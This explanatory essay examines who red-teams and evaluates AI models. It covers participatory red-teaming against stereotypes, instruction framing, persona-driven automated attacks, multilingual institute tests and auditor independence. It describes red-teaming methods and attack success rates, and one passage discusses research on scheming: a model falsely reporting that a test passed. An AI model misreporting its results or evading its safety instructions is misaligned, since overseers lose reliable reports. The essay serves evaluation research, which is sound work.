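estimated number of faults = faults team A found × faults team B found ÷ faults both found

If team A finds 40 faults, team B finds 30, and 12 are the same, the estimated total is 100, of which the teams have found 58. Two teams with similar training might share 24 faults instead, which would cut the estimate to 50. They would seem to have found 46 of 50 and might stop searching, although the model would be just as faulty as before. The formula assumes that the teams search independently, so similar teams will underestimate how much they have missed.

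The arbitrators mostly weighed both raters' arguments, and often identified the word behind the dispute. For example, raters disagreed about whether a fictional story containing stereotypes "promotes" them. A developer could use this to clarify the rule, but couldn't do so from two conflicting scores alone. Agreement among the raters was only moderate (an alpha of 0.50), and the researchers had no independent standard for checking whether the arbitrators' verdicts were better.

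### What experience finds and what it costs

In South Korea, *jibangdae* is a derogatory term for universities outside the Seoul area. Their graduates face prejudice at work and in dating. Outsiders can easily mistake this prejudice for a fair judgement of merit, although getting into an elite university depends partly on family income and where someone lives.

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 students and graduates of these universities to spend 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot express the prejudice. Most chose ChatGPT. The participants judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous.

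The participants drew on their own lives. One tutor, for example, had heard that parents in some districts only wanted tutors from prestigious universities, and tested how the chatbot would portray such a parent. Participants also noticed faults that an outsider might accept as realism. The most common, found 35 times, was an unstated assumption that regional graduates are inferior. In 27 cases, the chatbot described discrimination as a fact of life without criticising it. Participants consistently judged some replies harmful because they advised the user to overcome discrimination through personal effort.

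An outsider could reasonably object that a job seeker needs to know how employers behave. The participants saw merit in this objection too, and many made themselves classify arguments based on data as safe even when the arguments hurt. Part of the difficulty is therefore that people have different standards for what is safe, and experience of discrimination doesn't settle which standard to use.

One participant said that people who haven't experienced the stereotype can't ask the deeper questions. That may be true, but Kim and colleagues had no comparison group of outsiders, so they can't show that outsiders would have missed these faults. A fairer test would give graduates of Seoul universities the same task and have raters from both groups judge all the replies without knowing who prompted them.

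The participants' distress and negative mood rose sharply during the session. They also became more conscious of stigma and thought less of their group, although their individual self-esteem didn't change significantly. One participant said, "When the AI speaks, it feels like the whole world is speaking to me." Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers enough that they recommended follow-up support.

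Even so, most of them viewed the experience positively, and 14 said that 45 minutes was too short. Some felt proud of protecting others like themselves. Kim and colleagues didn't follow up with participants, so it is unclear whether the distress lasted. Without a comparison group, it is also unclear how much of it came from being the target and how much from reading offensive text.

The researchers excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma. This was sensible, but it means careful developers will often leave out some of the people a prejudice has hurt most. Developers could learn from them in other ways, such as interviews with proper support.

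If outsiders can provoke a known fault as well as members of the group can, members could describe what to look for and judge a sample of the results, while outsiders did most of the provoking. That would reduce members' exposure. However, some participants said their best follow-up questions came from recognising a familiar kind of discomfort in the chatbot's replies, and a written description might not convey this. A developer could try both arrangements and compare the faults found under each.

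### What the instructions ask for

Red teamers tend to find the kinds of problems they are asked to look for. Weidinger and colleagues sorted nearly 15,000 conversations by topic. The conversations came from their own exercise (STAR), an earlier one by Anthropic, a public contest at the DEF CON hacker conference, and real users who had flagged a chatbot for doing something undesirable. A cluster about gender and racial bias made up 25% of the STAR conversations but only 4% of Anthropic's and 1% of DEF CON's.

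None of the exercises matched the users' complaints well. About 30% of the flagged conversations concerned advice and recommendations, compared with 1% or less in each exercise. Some of those users may have complained because the advice was useless rather than harmful. But a developer who read only the red teams' reports would learn very little about the topic users complained about most.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* tests the influence of instructions more directly, using AI models as the red teamers. The researchers took five sets of instructions written for people, including those from the Korean study, and had a model rewrite them into 45 versions. Each version named physical harm, psychological harm or harm to autonomy, either broadly, more narrowly or with a specific example. An AI attacker used each version to attack five models, making 22,500 attacks in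 total, and another AI model scored the replies.

Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time when the instructions named a harm broadly, 16.1% when they were narrower, and 17.3% when they were most specific. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples (21.7% against 14.4% without) and less often when they defined the harm (15.1% against 18.7% without). But the examples and definitions came from the five original sets of instructions, so other differences between those sets may explain these results.

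The choice of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for the choice of model under attack. These factors would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21% respectively. The researchers conclude that coverage is largely a design decision. This is almost true by definition for the choice of harm, since a team that only looks for physical harm won't report much about psychological harm. Length, examples and definitions are more informative, because they changed the results without changing what the attacker had to look for.

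The simulations involved no people, so they can't show whether instructions matter more than identity. To find out, a developer could give half of a community's members open instructions and half specific ones, do the same with outsiders, and count the different faults each group finds. If members find more than outsiders only with open instructions, their background mainly helps them decide where to look, and a good list of what to check could give outsiders much of that advantage. If members find more with both kinds of instructions, outsiders would need more than a list to match them.

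### Harms that nobody listed

On standard tests, automated red teams find more faults than people do, and at lower cost. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that people are still needed, because such tests only measure how thoroughly an attacker searches a fixed list of harms. Whoever writes the list may not know what is missing. If developers left a harm out because it doesn't occur where they live, a more thorough search of the list won't reveal the omission.

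Gaikwad compares this with earlier failures in cryptography and medicine, where tests worked for what they covered but did not reveal problems elsewhere. Cryptographers spent years checking the mathematics of their systems, but a 1993 survey traced almost all cash machine fraud to faulty implementation and human procedures. Researchers calibrated pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

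Gaikwad accepts that it helps if users report harms the list omits and developers fix them in the next version. But incident databases rely mostly on English-language news, so they may never record harms to people whom English-speaking journalists don't cover.

Gaikwad also ran a small test on Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. Software translated 75 harmful requests from a standard English-language test into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. An automated judge found no unsafe replies in English, but 35 among the 375 replies in the other languages (9.3%), with at least five in each language. Nobody who speaks these languages checked the translations or the verdicts, so some of the 35 may be mistakes.

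The test shows that a model can pass a test in English and fail the same test in Yoruba, which is a narrower claim than the main argument. All the harms came from the English list, and no one from the communities concerned took part, so the test can't show that such people would add harms the list had missed. Translating an existing list into more languages also requires no outside judge.

Gaikwad names results that would count against his argument. The most relevant would be if an automated attacker working only from an English-centred list found harms specific to non-Western settings as often as evaluators native to those settings did. He also cites Weidinger and colleagues as evidence that evaluators catch the failures their background prepares them to expect. That study's results for raters fit this claim, but its results for attackers don't.

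### Simulated personas

If red teamers' backgrounds affect what they find, an AI model might be able to imitate people from different backgrounds. Deng, Kim and colleagues (*Persona Teaming*, 2025) gave a model descriptions of invented people and had it rewrite harmful requests as each person might. Two were red-teaming experts (a political strategist and a "historical revisionist") and two were ordinary users (a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor). In other runs, a program generated new personas to suit each request.

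An existing automated method succeeded in 11% of attacks. Adding the historical revisionist persona raised this to 28%, the best result. The strategist persona reached 18%, and the two ordinary-user personas reached 13% each. Invented expert personas reached 23%, and invented user personas 15%. Personas made the attacks more effective, especially when they were experts, but this is weak evidence that the personas found what members of a community would find.

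One reason is that all the requests started from a standard list of harms. A persona could change how the attacker asked, but was unlikely to add a harm that wasn't already on the list. The measures of variety also can't show whether the requests found different faults. One counts how rarely the requests repeat words, and the others compare how their meaning changed, so two requests could score as very different and still expose the same fault.

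The personas may also be caricatures. "Homemade" and "mom discreetly" were among the most distinctive terms in the mother's successful requests. Deng and colleagues admit that their personas can be stereotypical and fall far short of real experience, and they say the method isn't meant to reproduce what real people with those identities would do.

GPT-4o played the attacker, the target and the judge in these experiments, so the model that gave a harmful reply also had to recognise the fault in it. If it can't detect that telling a regional graduate to try harder might be harmful, it is unlikely to count that reply as a successful attack, whichever persona prompted it. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that an AI judge may be unreliable on subjective matters such as bias against marginalised communities.

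In a direct test, researchers would recruit people from a community, create personas that match them, and give both groups the same time and open instructions. Other members of the community would judge the results without knowing which came from people and which from personas. If the personas found most of the faults that the people found, developers could use personas instead and spare people a lot of distress. If the two groups found mostly different faults, developers would need both.

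A more modest approach is to use personas to help human red teamers. In *PersonaTeaming* (2026), 11 industry practitioners used a tool that let them write their own personas and edit the requests it generated. People could correct a caricature this way if they knew enough about the community to recognise one.

### Which findings an organisation accepts

A well-chosen red team changes nothing if the company ignores its reports. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 15 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. Eleven said red-teaming began only after the software was built, and four said it started just before release. A serious finding at that stage means expensive changes and a late launch, so managers have a reason not to want one.

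One interviewee's team found it could interrupt the sensors feeding an AI weather system. The developers could not fix the weakness, and the leadership angrily ordered the team to stop the attacks. Another interviewee's boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win.

Companies may also decide in advance what counts as a finding. An expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and checked whether the chatbot would repeat them. Someone hired for their different background would have little chance to draw on it in such a job. Interviewees gave vague answers when Ren and colleagues asked whom they were trying to protect, and few had used research on real users to decide which harms to look for.

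Red teamers often had little power to insist on their views. One project had six junior red teamers and seventeen senior engineers, and another team consisted of four part-time interns. One woman said her managers had gradually moved the review of AI-generated pornography from men to women, because men complained or left and managers thought women were less likely to quit. This account comes mainly from one of only two women interviewed, so it can't show how common the practice is.

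Working closely with the developers can also narrow what red teamers look for. One interviewee said that red teamers who know how a model was trained tend to look for faults suggested by its training, where the developers have already prepared defences. This gives some support for rotating red teamers, though outsiders may find it even harder to get developers to listen to them.

The interviews come from one country and include academics as well as company staff, so other organisations may behave differently. A developer can check its own record by logging who reported each fault, how serious independent judges thought it was, and whether anyone fixed it. If the developer fixes equally serious faults less often when interns or members of a minority report them, recruiting a more varied red team won't be enough.

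## Who the evaluators are and who chooses them

The company that makes a model usually decides who tests it and what happens to their findings. But contractors, non-profits and government institutes also assess leading models, and each has to recruit its own judges.

### Companies, contractors, non-profits and governments

Company teams know their own models best. Google's in-house safety experts, for instance, write the guidelines that its raters follow. But a company can influence what its staff publish. A former OpenAI employee says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that policy, communications and legal staff searched research papers for unflattering implications. He says this affected which projects people would take on. He is one anonymous source, but anyone who expects such a review has a reason to test something less likely to embarrass the company.

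Companies also hire specialists for skills their own staff lack, as OpenAI did with clinicians. Researchers who use specialists normally state the specialists' profession, since they chose them for it. Some, such as Jafari and colleagues, also say where the specialists trained.

METR is a non-profit that evaluates the most advanced models. According to Transformer, its founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies. Others came from groups tied to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and treats AI risk as a priority. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. That center's founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These careers show how people move between companies, non-profits and government, but not which disciplines,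 countries or languages METR's staff as a whole represent.

Government institutes also give incomplete information about their evaluators. Nine of them took part in a test of AI models in ten languages, for which *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) lists 46 contributors by name but not by profession. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) reports that Australia used researchers from Data61, part of its national science agency. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) could not establish what most members did in an earlier joint test, because the report on that test named only the institutes in charge.

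More is known about AI researchers in general than about evaluators. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) cite research that describes AI researchers as mostly white and Asian, English-speaking men. They write that because Western discussions of fairness often focus on race and gender, researchers may neglect India's divisions of caste, religion and language. Evaluators could be more varied than AI researchers as a whole, and each evaluation body could show whether they are by publishing demographic totals for its staff.

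An evaluator's academic discipline matters as well as their nationality. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that people trained in computing do most AI evaluation and mainly test a system's immediate output. A computer scientist can check whether a reply to the frightened user includes a helpline number. But it takes someone who knows how to study people to find out whether users ring it, or whether they talk to their families less after months with a chatbot. Schwartz and colleagues therefore want social and behavioural scientists to help design the tests.

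### One community or several?

Suppose a company's safety team, a non-profit and a government institute all approve a model. If the people in all three learnt what to worry about from the same books and forums, they may overlook the same danger. Their approvals, like those of a panel of similar judges, would then be weaker evidence than three independent opinions.

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, argue that AI safety has become a single "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied its online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Their opening example is a computer science student who reads *Superintelligence* with a campus group, chooses a career on the advice of online forums, and joins a company that builds language models, while spending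 evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. Ahmed and colleagues say that members of the community now work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations.

Funding also connects them. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, a funder with roots in effective altruism, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its main funder. Many of the researchers live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, where colleagues are often also friends or partners.

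Transformer also describes a paper on "scheming" research, which studies whether AI models secretly pursue their own aims. The paper warns that a small, overlapping group of researchers who were already worried about AI may read too much into odd behaviour, as some researchers did when they taught sign language to apes fifty years ago. A judge of AI behaviour can easily make the same mistake. If a model reports that a test passed when it didn't, the judge has to decide whether the model was deceptive or merely wrong, and a judge who expects deception may mistake an error for it.

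*Whose Safety?* (2026) repeats the charge of insularity and adds two others. One is that the AI safety movement has intellectual roots in eugenics. Even if true, this doesn't show that a particular test is wrong, because whether a model helps someone make a weapon doesn't depend on where the tester's ideas came from. The other is that companies design their safety frameworks internally, without consulting the communities affected. This is a stronger complaint about evaluation, because the frameworks help determine which dangers anyone tests for.

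An ethnography can show that people share ideas, but not that those ideas lead them to misjudge models. A researcher could test this by asking safety evaluators and equally skilled engineers from outside the field to read the same transcripts, then comparing how often readers agree within each group and across the two groups. If the groups disagree, the outsiders may have missed signs of deception that experienced evaluators recognise, or the evaluators may have overlooked innocent explanations that the outsiders noticed.

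### Expertise and open methods

Defenders of the field can reply that experts in any subject tend to know one another and talk alike. Radiologists share training and jargon, and few patients would prefer to have a scan read by someone without that background. AI safety researchers also worked almost alone for close to a decade, according to Transformer, so one would expect their network to be small. Excluding everyone with ties to it would exclude many of the people who know how to test an advanced model.

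Close ties also save time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compares to three years in other fields. University researchers would not necessarily be more independent, either. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which a large majority of computer science academics had worked for big technology companies or received money from them.

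This is a good defence of the evaluators' technical skill, but it is less convincing about their judgement of which dangers matter most, since shared training can pass on a mistaken priority as easily as a useful technique. People who warn of a catastrophe that hasn't happened also don't get the kind of feedback that radiologists get from biopsies.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, offers a different answer to Ahmed and colleagues. He accepts that a tight community risks "monoculture", but thinks outsiders can correct this if they can see and challenge the community's work. He proposes a code of eight principles, under which researchers would release their data and methods, report failures as well as successes, and commission at least one independent team to try to overturn any major safety claim. When publishing something would be dangerous, they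 would state what they had withheld, why, and who could see it.

Researchers don't seem to check each other's safety claims independently very often yet. Navaie reviewed ten safety papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. The sample is small, and he coded the papers alone. Even if 28% of all safety papers cited such a check, a random ten could plausibly include none.

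The results of his second audit, of eight influential papers, are less bleak than he suggests. He writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers. But on his scale from 0 to 2, where 1 means partial compliance, only red-teaming scored 0. Research on learning from human preferences scored 0.75, and the other two groups each scored 1.

Openness would help with some kinds of bias more than others. If an institute published its full list of test questions, a migrants' organisation could point out that none of them covered fear of the police, even without a computer powerful enough to run the model. But the organisation would need access to the model to show that it gives dangerous advice, and someone with influence over the next test would have to listen.

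### Judging in ten languages

The international network of government AI institutes has tried to bring in judges from several countries. In the exercise Vij and colleagues describe, the institutes began with 699 English prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety instructions. They translated these, some only in part, into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, and kept the English for comparison.

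Singapore's institute gave the prompts to two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and had a third model judge the replies. Each institute's own annotators then checked the replies in one to three languages. They decided whether each reply was acceptable and whether the model had refused. When the automated judge and the annotator disagreed, the annotator's verdict counted.

| Language | Verdicts on which the automated judge and the annotators differed |
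|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili and Malay | 5% or less |

Most often, the automated judge and human annotators disagreed because a model gave a warning and then provided the harmful information anyway. In one example, a user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained that the hair needs its root and proper storage, and suggested talking to a lawyer. The automated judge accepted the answer as factual and suitably cautious. The human annotator rejected it because the tone and detail seemed to encourage the test.

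A different reviewer might have reached the same verdict as the automated judge. Vij and colleagues acknowledge that most languages had few reviewers and little cross-checking, and that annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. The 18.9% for Japanese therefore reflects some human inconsistency as well as the automated judge's errors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the human verdicts "expert assessment" in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). When Vij and colleagues explain the choice of languages, they mention linguistic expertise, which isn't the same as training in judging harm.

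The Cantonese results show that a verdict can depend on where the judge lives. Canada's institute translated the prompts into the Cantonese of Hong Kong, but judged the replies by the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt, meant to test whether a model would help with a copyright violation, concerned T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The poem's copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so the request involved no violation there. A Cantonese speaker in a country with a longer copyright term could correctly have reached the opposite verdict.

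The institutes also noticed that replies in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi avoided direct refusals, which would seem impolite. Paul, who dislikes blunt answers, would probably approve, but Ruth might complain that the user couldn't tell whether the model had refused.

In July 2025, the network tested AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) explains that the test covered English and eight other languages and used two automated judges. These judges did worse than the one in the earlier test. The UK AI Security Institute reports that their verdicts differed from human verdicts in about 23 to 28% of cases on average, and that they were more lenient than humans in most languages because they missed nuances and inconsistencies.

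### Writing the test and running it

Kenya can supply a test's annotators without deciding what the test measures. Adan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of authority. Design authority is control over what an evaluation tests and how it scores results. Infrastructure authority is control over the computers, data, money and model access that the evaluation needs.

The institutes that led each of the network's three joint tests also ran the models. Kenya's institute annotated Kiswahili replies in the multilingual test and had a larger role in the agent test, where it wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. But a lead institute ran Kenya's tasks and scored them with its own tools. If Kenyan researchers thought the lead institute had misread a Kiswahili reply, they could object, but no published document shows that they could change the scoring and rerun the test.

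Poverty doesn't fully explain this. Canada also has no documented model runs in any of the three tests, although it wrote the analyses for Cantonese and Farsi. Either country may have preferred its role, but the documents don't record whether it did.

Adan and colleagues also note that in the test of agents, automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India has no institute in the network, and Kenya had little control over the tools, so the people best placed to spot the errors had the least power to fix them. The multilingual test doesn't fit this pattern as well, since its largest gap was in Japanese, although Japan ran its own tests, and Kiswahili had one of the smallest gaps. A lack of control can make errors harder to correct even if it didn't cause them.

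More computing power wouldn't always give people more say. A study of AI in fetal ultrasound, led from Barcelona, needed only one consumer-grade graphics card. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans, and African clinicians received credit as co-authors for collecting images, but the design and analysis took place elsewhere. By contrast, Sunbird AI in Uganda used a foundation's grant to design and run its own evaluation of speech recognition. Adan and colleagues rate its independence as high, although the grant will run out.

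### Independent and alike, or varied and dependent

People often ask for evaluators who are both "independent" and "diverse", but neither quality guarantees the other. A non-profit could refuse all money from developers and still hire everyone from one circle of friends in Berkeley. Developers couldn't use funding to pressure its staff into hiding a fault, but the staff might all fail to consider that a migrant may be afraid to call a crisis line. A company could hire clinicians from thirty countries and let its lawyers decide which of their findings to publish. The clinicians would probably notice more faults, but the public might never hear about them.

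Uhura, a benchmark for African languages, shows that evaluators aren't always clearly separate from the companies they evaluate. An African research community designed it, but tested OpenAI's models with free credits from OpenAI, and several authors had ties to a model provider. This doesn't mean that they softened their results, but OpenAI could make their next study more expensive by withholding free credits.

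Anyone can download the two models used in the joint multilingual test, so the institutes didn't need a developer's permission to test them. But most of the institutes depended on Singapore to run the tests. Adan and colleagues therefore define independence as freedom from undue influence by either the developer or whoever supplies the resources. They add that evaluators must be able to repeat their tests and continue their work after a project's funding ends.

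An evaluator under pressure needs secure funding and a right to publish, while one with blind spots needs colleagues who would test different things. More money won't help with blind spots if it is spent on hiring people who share them.

### Rules for choosing evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Embedded evaluators could see unreleased models and question the engineers, which most outsiders can't do. They would also socialise with the people whose work they were judging, which could make them less impartial. Whether they stay independent will depend on who picks them, who can dismiss them, and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes.

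Later that month, both companies and four others signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for an external auditor. An external auditor works outside the company but can still owe the job to it. At the state level, Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits and California's AB 1405 for a registry of auditors. Annual audits make it harder for a developer to rely on an old result, and a registry helps outsiders find out who the auditors are. Neither protects auditors' independence without rules on who may audit whom, such as a ban on auditing a recent employer.

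Rotating firms needs to be a separate requirement, because a developer could otherwise use the same registered firm every year. Some financial auditing rules require this rotation, but a new firm might not bring a very fresh view if its staff came from the same few organisations as the last firm's.

Navaie suggests choosing by lottery which safety claims an outside team must check, so that researchers can't steer the team away from weak claims. Regulators could also use a lottery to choose the auditors from a registry. This would stop developers from picking a lenient auditor, but the panel would only be as varied as the registry. If 90 of 100 registered auditors came from the same professional circle, a random panel of three would come entirely from that circle 73% of the time.

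A regulator that wanted a mix of evaluators would have to ask for one and decide what kind. It could, for example, reserve a place for someone from outside computing or for a speaker of a language in which the model often fails. Forum AI's advisory board is bipartisan, but two Americans from opposing parties may both know little about how a chatbot's advice sounds in Kiswahili.

Kenya's experience suggests that a place on the panel may not be enough. Adan and colleagues recommend that everyone who joins a joint test get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the work and have the right to publish. Kenya's institute could then choose a danger that matters to Kenyans, write the scoring rules, run the test and repeat it when the developer releases a new model.
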